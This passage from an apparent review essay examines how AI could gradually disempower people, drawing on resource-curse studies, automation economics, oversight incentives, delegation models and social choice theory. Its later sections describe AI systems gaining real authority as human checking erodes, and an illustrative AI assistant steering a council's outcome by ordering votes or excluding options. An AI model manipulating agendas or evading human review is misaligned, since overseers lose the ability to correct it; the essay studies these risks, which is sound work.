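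Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the comparison statistically, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and checked whether a country's fuel exports, as a percentage of its economy, predicted its score five years later. Higher fuel exports predicted a lower score even after he allowed for the country's earlier score, its income per person, the Muslim share of its population and its membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By his estimate, a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports came to 46% of the economy in 1995, would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil alone.

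Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. Ross explains that farm exports bring the state less money and employ more of the population. This result fits the argument about AI, since it suggests that a source of wealth is harmless if it needs many workers. But farming differs from oil in both respects, so the comparison cannot show whether employment or state income made the difference.

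Ross then looked for how oil affects democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes tended to be more democratic a year later, and including taxes in the model shrank the effect of oil by 17%. Military spending accounted for perhaps another 6%, on weaker evidence. Most of the effect remained unexplained, and the link between taxes and democracy faded when he used a lag of two or three years. His measure of taxes also included taxes on company profits. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would therefore have counted as tax-funded, so his data cannot show whether it matters that the taxpayers are people.

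A deeper problem with comparing countries is that oil-rich ones may differ from the rest in ways no researcher has measured, and those differences could be keeping them undemocratic. When Ross allowed separately for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, the effect of oil fell by about 40%, though it stayed statistically significant. A stricter method, fixed effects, removes every lasting difference between countries by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that under this method the effect of oil was no longer significant, and that almost nothing else in the model was significant either, except income and the country's earlier score.

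In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used records going back to 1800 to follow countries from before they had oil, and concluded that there was no resource curse. Andersen and Ross returned to the same data and models in *The big oil change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find a "pronounced resource curse" from about 1980. Their explanation is that governments in developing countries became able to capture the income from their own oil only during the 1970s. The finding calls for some caution, because researchers who split their data at a chosen date have more chances of finding an effect. But many governments did nationalise their oil industries in that decade, which is a reason for the split independent of the democracy scores.

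If that explanation is right, a valuable resource does political harm only when the government collects the money from it directly. A government that taxed or owned a handful of very profitable AI companies would resemble an oil state after 1980. But most governments have no such companies at home. If AI replaced workers in these countries and the profits went abroad, their governments would lose taxes on wages without gaining anything like oil income. The oil studies provide little evidence about what would follow.

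In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, Ross (2013) calls the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. That helps the argument, but keeping a dictator in office is different from turning a democracy into a dictatorship, which would have to happen in the countries where most AI companies are based.

### People with power but no work, and with work but no power

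Norway is the usual counterexample. Ross saw no visible harm from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States, and his model predicts that oil does less harm in richer countries. He imagined a country of 20 million people that begins exporting 10 billion dollars' worth of oil a year. Within five years, it would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income per person started at 800 dollars, but only 0.16 if it started at 8,000 dollars.

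Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. But its economy still depends on its people's work. Fuel exports came to about 13% of its economy in 1995, less than a third of Kuwait's figure. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can absorb a lot of money that few of its citizens worked for, but not that one would survive if hardly anyone's work mattered.

Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Most have stopped working, they do not serve in the army, and many draw more from the state than they pay in. Yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. A defender of the theory can reply that today's workers have parents and expect to grow old, so a government that took away pensions would soon have trouble with the people it does need. That is a fair reply, but it implies that people whose labour nobody needs can keep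 political power for decades through votes and family ties, both of which would still exist if nobody worked.

Slavery is the opposite case, in which people's work is needed but gives them little power. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people but gave them neither wages nor votes. So needing someone's work is not enough to make an institution serve that person. The worker must also be able to refuse, which depends on the law, whether workers can organise and who has the weapons.

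The premise is more plausible if it says that institutions serve people because people can refuse to work, but it also means the danger could come sooner. Workers lose their leverage when an employer can get through a strike without them, which may happen long before machines do all the work. A newspaper that could publish for three months using AI systems would have little to fear from a walkout, even if it preferred to employ journalists the rest of the time.

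### Where is the resistance?

In most of *Gradual Disempowerment*, people put up with what happens to them. The paper mentions protest and revolution mainly to explain how automated security forces would prevent them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this passivity implausible and objects that every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse.

Workers have often resisted automation. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička says that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones. He can imagine a political bloc of people whose living depends on the AI industry confronting a bloc of people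 who have lost out because of it.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would go the same way. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection, and the Communist Party of China can restrict both the technology and what people say about it. The United States has left its AI companies much freer. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment that is global and permanent.

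The prediction might change the outcome. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A prediction that AI will take control of society could instead prove false because people believe it and act to stop the takeover. Jedlička calls a sufficiently large upheaval of this kind a "social singularity", in which the expectation of advanced AI changes society, and then the course of AI, before the technology arrives.

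The criticism is largely fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether institutions would check one another, and argue that they might not. But the force of resistance seems to depend on whether employers still need the people resisting. The writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios could not yet make films without them. Employers were learning to do without the Luddites' skills, and soldiers put the movement down. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. His objection is therefore strongest while people still have something to withhold, but the theory is mostly about the later period, when they no longer do.

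Timing matters a great deal, because sudden job losses among lawyers or programmers would give people a reason to organise while they still had leverage. Relative disempowerment would give them much less reason, since it might feel like prosperity until a late stage. Jedlička thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before an eruption of unrest that almost nobody saw coming, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against taking comfort from societies' escapes from earlier technological traps, because only the societies that survived are around to draw that lesson.

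He makes the same criticisms of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes another slow route to catastrophe. In her scenario, harms from AI accumulate: manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on digital and biological security, mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights. Society could survive any one of these, but together they weaken it until some event sets off a collapse from which it cannot recover.

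In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions break down, while in *Gradual Disempowerment* they may run very well but no longer for people's benefit. An observer of her scenario should see more and more serious incidents along the way, whereas an observer of the other might see lower crime and faster growth. Her scenario is therefore easier to detect, and it would also give Jedlička's resisters more to rally against.

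### Proposals without a plan

Kulveit and colleagues first want statisticians to report AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and track how complicated legislation becomes. Governments could then require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. To strengthen people's influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, rules that keep laws and AI output understandable, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests at machine speed.

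Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the limits they propose. Every limit on AI costs money, and the more it costs, the more a company gains by evading it. If a rule required a person to approve every loan, a bank could comply by paying someone to click "approve" every three seconds. A country that limited AI alone might fall behind those that did not, so the most powerful economies could be the ones where people had the least say. The proposed limits are therefore mostly stopgaps. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research into "system-wide alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and machines working for people. They admit that they have no compelling picture of what such a society would look like, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

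They also say that it would not be enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend. As with the production web, one can object that a faithful assistant would warn its user before she lost her leverage. But her employer would have an equally faithful assistant helping it manage without her, so good advice to both would not change which of them could refuse the other.

Drago and Laine are more hopeful. They want developers to favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them, and they want both the technology and political power spread more widely. The advantage of this approach is that people's work would still be needed, whereas a basic income would only make up for the loss of that need. But companies would have to keep choosing tools for their workers even when replacing them with a machine would cost less.

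## Economic models of why firms automate

A company that keeps its workers when a machine would cost less gives up profit. How much it gives up, and whether it can afford to, depends on wages, the price of the machine and what its rivals do. Economists have long modelled these choices, and their recent models cover AI that could do almost any task.

### The task model

Most recent models build on 2018 work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who divided production into tasks instead of jobs. An insurance clerk, for example, reads letters, checks policies, works out payments and calms angry customers. The insurer automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than the clerk. The clerk may keep her job for years while the tasks in it change.

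When an insurer moves a task from clerks to a machine, it needs fewer clerks. But automation also makes insurance cheaper, which leaves customers with more to spend, partly on things that people still make. New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*. Lower wages slow automation too, because when displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, wages fall and the next machine saves the employer less.

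These forces have mostly kept people in work so far. But in *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) cite evidence that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) give a reason why new tasks might not keep people in work in the end. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.) A new job such as writing prompts for chatbots only combines old abilities, like defining a goal, reading a text and judging it. If machines have all those abilities, they can do the new job from the start. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the economist Laurence Kotlikoff adds that very few people can invent new tasks or products, and that AI is already better than people at some of this inventing.

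The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that when automation proceeds smoothly, a firm switches from worker to machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself makes the economy no more productive. A worker may therefore lose her whole wage while her employer at first saves very little. The productivity gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

### The AI layoff trap

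Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why firms would keep dismissing workers even if they could all see that those workers were also their customers. In their model, identical firms in one industry each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Suppose there are ten firms, and each task costs 1 in wages if a worker does it or 0.3 if AI does. Automating a task then saves 0.7, which they call *s*.

The worker recovers 30% of her lost wage through another job or benefits, so her income falls by 0.7. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by 0.35, which is *ℓ*, the demand lost per automated task. Each further task is harder to automate than the last. The cost of fitting AI into the next task is *k*, here 1, times the share of tasks already automated.

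If the ten firms decided together, they would stop when the saving on the next task only just covered the lost sales and the cost of fitting in the AI. They would automate a share of

(s − ℓ)/k = (0.7 − 0.35)/1 = 35%.

A firm that decides alone makes a different calculation. Its former workers bought from all ten firms, so it suffers a tenth of the lost sales and its rivals suffer the rest. With *N* for the number of firms, it automates

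(s − ℓ/N)/k = (0.7 − 0.035)/1 = 66.5%.

Their profit formula gives the following changes in one firm's profit, compared with its profit if no firm in the industry automated. Each change is a percentage of the firm's original wage bill.

| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1% | −3.8% |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +11.1% | +1.2% |

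The firm earns more by automating 66.5%, whatever the others do. All ten therefore gain 1.2% when they could have gained 6.1%. Workers' total income, including what they recover, falls to 53% of its old level instead of 76%. Foresight does not help, because no firm is wrong about what the others will do.

Competition makes the problem worse in this model, although people usually expect it to discipline firms. A monopolist would stop automating at 35% because it would bear all the lost sales itself, while firms in a very crowded industry would automate close to 70%. Better AI does not help either. If AI produces more per task than a worker did, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but none gains any when they all do so.

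The example also quantifies the competitive pressure that Critch's production web scenario depends on. A firm that was alone in holding back from automation would be worse off by about 5% of its original wage bill. That might bankrupt a supermarket with thin margins, but a very profitable software company could absorb it.

### Taxing automation or sharing its proceeds

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm that automating it does to the firm's rivals. In the example, the tax is nine-tenths of 0.35, or 0.315, which cuts the saving per task from 0.7 to 0.385. A firm deciding alone then stops automating at 35% of its tasks.

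A universal basic income would not have this effect. It gives customers the same extra money whether or not a firm automates its next task, so it raises sales without changing what the firm gains by automating that task, and the firm still chooses 66.5%. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason, since a firm that keeps 60% of its profit still wants to maximize that profit. Basic income could even widen the gap if higher sales attracted more firms into the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see a role for basic income in protecting living standards, and say that their result does not cover every design.

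Other proposals narrow the gap in their model. If workers received all of the firms' profits as shareholders, each firm would automate 63.6%. If nine of the ten firms agreed to act together, those nine would automate 38.5%, but each could earn more by leaving the agreement. Retraining and wage insurance do better. If laid-off workers recovered 80% of their wages instead of 30%, firms would automate 69%, while the joint optimum would rise to 60%. The gap shrinks mainly because the industry loses fewer sales when workers are laid off. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

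The 35% in the example is the level of automation that maximises profits, and it rises as AI gets cheaper. If AI cost nothing, firms paying the same tax would automate 65% of their tasks. The tax therefore does not ensure that people's work stays necessary. A government that wanted workers to keep their bargaining power would have to set the tax higher and accept lower output or profits.

The tax would also be hard to collect because the authorities would have to count automated tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the authorities could estimate the number from payrolls and purchasing records, but a new company that never employed anyone has no earlier payroll for comparison. Firms could also move their automated work abroad unless several countries taxed it together.

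### How far the trap depends on its assumptions

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, falling wages are one of the forces that slow automation, but the basic model holds wages fixed. If lay-offs instead push the wage down from 1 to 0.6, AI saves only 0.3 per task. Taking that wage as given, a firm deciding alone would automate 28% of its tasks, while firms deciding together would automate 9%. Falling wages therefore slow automation a great deal, but firms deciding alone still automate more than they would together. This gap would disappear if wages fell almost to the cost of AI.

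The model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If they spent half their profits this way, each firm would automate 63.6% instead of 66.5%. If they spent nine-tenths, it would automate about 52%. The result holds under both changes but becomes weaker.

A more serious doubt concerns what the model counts as a loss. In the basic version, firms make the same quantity of goods however much they automate. Lower demand reduces prices, so customers pay less for the same goods, but the model measures only money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this problem for more productive AI, saying that their measure understates consumers' gains and that they do not claim better AI makes society worse off overall.

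They also argue that a model of one industry understates the danger, because laid-off workers buy less from every industry. That is true, but total spending also depends on what owners do with their profits. If owners invest them in data centres, total spending could hold up, and the economy would shift towards making computer chips, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, without a general collapse in demand.

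The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass lay-offs, since cheaper production normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale, and they describe their finding as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

### What one generation leaves the next

Spending on data centres can replace workers' spending only if somebody keeps investing. *Robots Are Us*, a paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues first circulated in 2015, describes an economy where investment declines. In its life-cycle model, people work when young and live partly on their savings when old. Smart machines lower the wages of the young, who then save less. Over time the economy has less capital (its stock of machines, buildings and equipment), and it can end up producing less than before the smart machines arrived.

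In *Robots Are Us*, automation does damage by reducing saving. People who are old when the machines arrive may do well, at the expense of those born later. This can happen even if the rich still want to buy more, unlike the collapse in demand that Alex Imas describes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, which occurs if most people cannot afford the output and the rich already have all they want.

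Benzell and colleagues find that redistribution can prevent this decline if governments target the right skills and generations. Blunter measures may backfire, and *Robots Are Us* (2017), a later version of the paper, gives compulsory open-source technology as an example. Governments would therefore need to know a good deal about who was losing and when, which would be difficult during rapid change.

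Skills can run down in the same way as savings. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which junior jobs prepare people for senior ones. The most harmful machine in this model is one only just good enough for firms to adopt it for junior tasks. It lowers long-run output because fewer people choose careers that depend on experience, and the supply of experienced workers shrinks. A much more productive machine raises output and welfare despite this loss of experience, but firms that compare costs as in the task model have no reason to wait for it.

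### Wages as automation nears completion

Korinek and Suh study what happens to wages when machines can do nearly everything. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each, and assume that machines become able to do steadily more complex tasks. The tasks complement one another, as in building a house, where extra bricklaying is little use without a plumber.

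In this model, automation raises wages at first because workers concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do, and those tasks limit total output. Eventually, so few of these tasks remain that labour is no longer scarce. Some people then have to do work that a machine could do equally well, and competition lowers everyone's wage to the cost of using a machine for that work.

The table applies their formula to one of their examples, an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that depend strongly on one another. Wages and output both start at 1.

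| Tasks automated | Wage | Output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 | 84% |
| 87% | 4.4 | 10.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 | 14% |
| 91% | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold as machines take over the first four-fifths of the work, then fall back to their starting level as machines take over the next tenth. If a real economy followed this path, decades of rising wages would be no evidence that workers were safe. Tracking labour's share of income would also provide very little warning until late in the process.

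The table holds capital fixed. When capital grows, workers have more equipment to work with and their labour stays scarce for longer, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and wages can rise forever. If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within five, output grows up to ten times as fast but wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation and recover once investment catches up.

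In the basic model, one representative household owns all the capital and does all the work. It loses its wages but collects the returns on its machines, so it ends up richer. People who own only their labour would lose their wages without collecting those returns, and the model does not show how many such people there would be.

Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", which a society reserves for people even though machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible. A law that allowed only people to be judges would protect their wages and also keep some decisions in human hands. Slowing automation more broadly could also bring workers large gains, though society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

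### The case that human work keeps its value

Many economists doubt that human work will lose its value, partly because of bottlenecks. A hospital with software that reads scans instantly still needs someone to lift patients, reassure them and notice when one looks worse than yesterday. The faster the software becomes, the more the hospital gains from another good nurse. In Korinek and Suh's table, this effect raises wages until machines do four-fifths of the tasks. It lasts as long as enough important tasks remain that machines cannot do or that people do not want them to do.

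Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give a related reason in *Organizing Intelligence*. All three work at Google DeepMind, and two are economists. In their example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers have the reverse scores. The weaker skill holds a worker back, so each scores only 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both scores 5. A team can therefore beat an AI system that outperforms each member alone. When they introduce AI that matches the average person working alone, all 14 workers stay employed, but the specialists' pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90 because firms can copy the AI at will and the extra output lowers prices.

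The other main reason is comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time from her legal work. Similarly, suppose an hour of computer time can produce either 200 dollars' worth of drug research or four business letters, while a person writes one letter an hour. Each letter the computer writes costs 50 dollars in lost research, so hiring a person is cheaper at any wage below 50 dollars an hour.

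This argument is sound, but it shows only that people can find something useful to do, not that they will earn a good wage. The lawyer cannot add hours to her day, but companies can build more computers. If they built so many that the best remaining use of an hour of computer time was worth four dollars, an hour of the person's work would be worth only one dollar.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes *bottleneck work*, which is essential for growth, from *supplementary work*, which is not. In his model, companies automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people permanently, because computers have more valuable uses. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks much of today's work might fall into this group. Wages settle at the value of the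 computing power needed to replace the worker. In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin present the paper as a formal version of the comparative-advantage argument.

In this economy, everyone can have a job and still contribute little to growth. Restrepo finds that the labour share approaches zero. In a passage reprinted by the newsletter fasterplease, he writes, "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse." In the economy he describes, growth would barely change if half of us stopped.

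These predictions concern a distant limit. *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), describes it as a world with AGI and abundant computing power. As long as computing power is expensive or AI cannot do some important tasks, the bottleneck argument applies and workers may do very well. The models differ much less in how they explain wages than in which tasks they assume machines will master and how soon. Economic theory cannot settle which of those assumptions are right.

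### From automating tasks to delegating decisions

In these models, machines take over work from people, but the owners still decide what the firm makes and can remove the machines. The models therefore support the claim that automation is profitable, but they do not show that machines will also take over decisions. Firms could have a similar incentive to reduce human oversight, however, because checking a machine's decisions is also work they must pay for.

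In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what employers have to pay employees to check AI output carefully. They concluded that this amount rises as AI becomes more reliable, according to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. Employees find it hard to stay vigilant for mistakes that almost never occur, and they can see that a careful review will probably find nothing.

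A more accurate AI can make it more expensive for an employer to motivate an employee to check the AI's work. Suppose checking a document takes effort she values at one dollar and always catches any mistake. Her employer cannot see whether she checked, so it pays her a bonus when the document turns out to be right. If the AI gets one document in ten wrong, checking raises her chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 10 dollars to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI gets one in a hundred wrong, the bonus must be at least 100 dollars, and she would collect it 99 times in 100 even if she never checked.

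If the AI makes one mistake in a hundred decisions, the employer should pay that bonus only if a mistake costs it more than 10,000 dollars. The check itself takes only a dollar's worth of effort, so it would be worth making if a mistake costs more than 100 dollars. When a mistake costs between 100 and 10,000 dollars, a sensible employer lets the AI decide alone, even though a person could have prevented the mistakes with little effort. If the AI makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, the range is 1,000 to 1 million dollars.

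Employers have other ways to pay for checking. They could reward each mistake that an employee finds, which in the example would cost one dollar per document on average. They could also plant mistakes, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Both methods need someone who can recognise a mistake with certainty. They would work well for sums and badly for decisions such as whom to promote, where the firm may never find out that it chose wrongly.

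Bastani and Cachon also expect responses other than relying entirely on AI. An employer might delay adopting the AI, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps its employees alert. Bastani and Cachon recommend AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look for mistakes. But competition probably favours employers that stop checking the AI's work, as long as mistakes stay rare and the cost of each one is modest.

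In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) find that AI lowers the cost of satisfactory work more than that of excellent work, so employers must pay more to keep employees trying hard. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) compare people and AI at each level of a company, counting the risk of errors as part of the cost. They identify conditions under which middle managers are especially exposed. Each remaining manager would then have more to supervise and less time for each decision. Their result assumes that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the pay of more skilled people, and they calculate what would be cheapest for a company, which may differ from what companies do.

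Imas and colleagues describe another way decisions could pass from people to AI. They distinguish *competence* (skill at tasks) from *coordination* (how well workers combine their efforts as a firm grows). Human firms stop gaining from growth at some size because people lose information when they pass work on and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI system might avoid both problems.

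In simulations, whether specialists lose their jobs gradually or all at once depends largely on which AI ability improves. In one simulation, AI systems get better at tasks but coordinate slightly less well than the best human coordinators. A mixed firm of people and AI systems gradually cuts its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to none. In another, the AI's task skills stay fixed while its coordination improves. All 12 specialists keep their jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, just above the human average of 0.78. Firms made up entirely of AI systems then become cheaper than human ones, and all 12 lose their jobs at once.

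Imas and colleagues say these numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. They also note that today's AI systems coordinate badly, citing tests in which teams of them failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. If AI coordination improved enough that larger firms always produced more per worker, they expect a single AI firm would supply each very large market. Such a firm would escape the layoff trap because it would bear all the lost sales itself, but its customers would have no other supplier.

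During the gradual decline, managers work alongside the AI and can notice what they are giving up. In the sudden case, the human firms may never have delegated anything, and their managers could read every report and overrule every bad suggestion until their customers left for a cheaper supplier. A law requiring human approval of important decisions would then protect people's authority only if it also applied to companies that never had human staff.

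## Models of who decides when choices are delegated

A manager may have little control over what she approves, even when the law requires her approval. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this happens between people. With a few changes, the explanation also fits a manager who signs what an AI system proposes.

### Why the better informed get their way

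In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate look for a project. Neither knows at first which projects are good, but both can put effort into finding out. The subordinate recommends the project he likes best, which may do more for his career than for the company. If the boss has done her own research, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves his proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and a project chosen blindly could be a disaster. The subordinate then has real authority, even though she could overrule him.

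Before the cost of her own research, the boss can expect to gain

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Here *B* is how much she values her favourite project, *E* is the probability that she finds it, and *e* is the probability that the subordinate finds his. If she approves his favourite, she gets a fraction *α* of *B* on average, so *α* is close to 1 when they want much the same thing.

Suppose a purchasing manager has an AI system that recommends suppliers. Her own best choice is worth 100 dollars per contract. Finding it with probability E takes effort worth 50E² dollars, so finding it with certainty takes effort worth 50 dollars. She does best by setting E to 1 − αe.

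| What the AI system offers | Manager decides | AI in effect decides | Manager's gain per contract, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals for half the contracts, worth $60 each to her | 70% | 15% | $54.50 |
| Proposals for every contract, worth $60 each | 40% | 60% | $68.00 |
| Proposals for every contract, worth $90 each | 10% | 90% | $90.50 |

In the first row, neither the manager nor the AI finds a supplier for the remaining 15% of contracts. The manager gains from each improvement in the AI, but the share of contracts she actually decides falls from 70% to 10%. Her formal authority does not change.

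A heavier workload has a similar effect. If she oversees ten systems of the middle kind, and her effort depends on the total amount of research she does, she properly examines only 4% of the contracts from each. Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss is more likely to approve without checking when the decision is urgent. They mention company directors who first get involved when they receive the annual report and usually have to accept it for lack of time.

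A boss also has a reason to give a human subordinate formal authority. A subordinate who expects her to overrule him puts less effort into finding projects, and he may accept lower pay in return for the right to decide. An AI system doesn't need that right as a motive to work or as a substitute for pay, so a company has less to gain from granting it, but just as much to gain from following the system's advice. If so, AI systems could come to determine many decisions in practice while people kept the formal right to make all of them.

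Another difference is that the boss in the model knows how closely the subordinate's interests match hers, whereas a manager cannot read an AI system's learned goal. If she believes that its proposals are worth $90 to her when they are worth $60, she checks too little and gains $63.50 per contract instead of $68, a modest loss. If she still believes this when the proposals are worth nothing to her, she gains $9.50 instead of the $50 she would gain by researching every contract. She should notice an error that large from the tenth of contracts she examines, provided that she can recognise a good supplier.

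Sometimes a boss lets a subordinate go ahead but can stop him later at a cost, much as a legislature can remove a president by impeachment. Aghion and Tirole call this *contingent delegation*. The boss intervenes only when the mistake would cost her more than reversing it, so control passes to the subordinate as the cost of reversal rises. If cancelling a contract costs 30 dollars, she will cancel one that would lose her 40. But if the staff who could arrange a replacement have left, cancelling might cost 60, and she would let the contract stand even though she knew it was wrong.

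### Counting the groups that can settle a choice

Groups such as boards, courts and parliaments make many important decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, model how such groups could lose control to AI. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision.

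A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. They also identify three ways people could lose influence. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain a say of their own. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

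In a constructed example of how the metrics work, a five-seat committee decides by majority. Any three members can settle a choice, so there are 10 minimal decisive coalitions, one for each way to pick three members out of five. AI systems then take over some of the seats and always vote alike.

| Seats held by AI systems | Minimal decisive coalitions | People in each coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
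| 2 | 4 | 1 in three of them, 3 in the other |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

With two seats, the AI systems need only one person's support, while the people can win without them only if all three agree. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, the AI systems would be on the winning side seven times in eight. With a third seat, they no longer need anyone's support. Moon and Boudreaux want their metrics to detect this kind of acceleration, in which one more small change has a much larger effect than the last.

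Under disenfranchisement, by contrast, the number of minimal coalitions falls from 10 to 3 if the committee shrinks from five people to three and AI takes no seats. It falls to 1 if only one person is left.

Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of this erosion as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Whether this is a loss of human control depends on who belongs to the coalition, since a jury that must reach a unanimous verdict also has just one minimal decisive coalition, made up of all 12 jurors. A proof that such an end state exists is no evidence that real institutions are moving towards it.

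### Choosing the winner by setting the agenda

An AI system can control an agenda without holding a seat. Suppose three councillors have to choose between plans A, B and C for an empty site:

- Ana prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C, and C to A.
- Cara prefers C to A, and A to B.

Two of the three councillors prefer plan A to plan B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so their collective preferences form a cycle. An AI assistant arranges the votes. The councillors first choose between two plans, then between the winner and the remaining plan.

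| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

If each councillor votes for the plan they prefer, the plan that the assistant holds back for the second vote wins, so whoever sets the order picks the winner. Tactical voting can change which plan wins under a given order. In the first row, Ana could foresee that A would lose to C and vote for B in the first vote, and B would then win. But an assistant that expected all three councillors to look ahead could still produce any result by choosing a different order.

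Any two councillors can outvote the third throughout, so somebody who counted only the coalitions in the council's votes would see no change.

Cycles like this are fairly rare in small groups. If each councillor were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle would arise about 6% of the time. Councillors can break a cycle by reporting how strongly they feel about each option, not just how they rank them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists in the field are now interested in what becomes possible when they relax restrictive assumptions.

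Without a cycle, one plan beats both of the others and wins whatever the order. The assistant can then stop it only by leaving it off the list, which is probably the more serious danger. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. A board that sees three candidates out of 400 applicants has little idea which of the others it might have preferred.

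The company that uses an AI adviser may not control this selection either. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that the vendor limits which recommendations a model can realistically produce. Vendors train their models towards values such as safety and honesty. Customers can write instructions and employees can rephrase their questions, but this changes the advice only within the range set by that training.

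Park measures the required movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a model recommends the more cautious of two options 90% of the time, reversing its usual recommendation takes a shift of at least 0.51 units, rising to 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. A model with a strong initial preference may therefore be almost impossible to move.

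Park gave models 20 business decisions with two options each, and separately had them rank the interests of different stakeholders. The models were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after its alignment training. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The leading commercial models were at least about as rigid. In the ranking tasks, training changed whose interests Llama favoured but did not make it neutral.

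Park could compare versions before and after training only for Llama, so the evidence about the commercial models is indirect. Some rigidity is desirable, since few companies would want an adviser that any manager could persuade to be dishonest. A manager can still ignore the advice, but she is less likely to do so if she has not researched the alternatives, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

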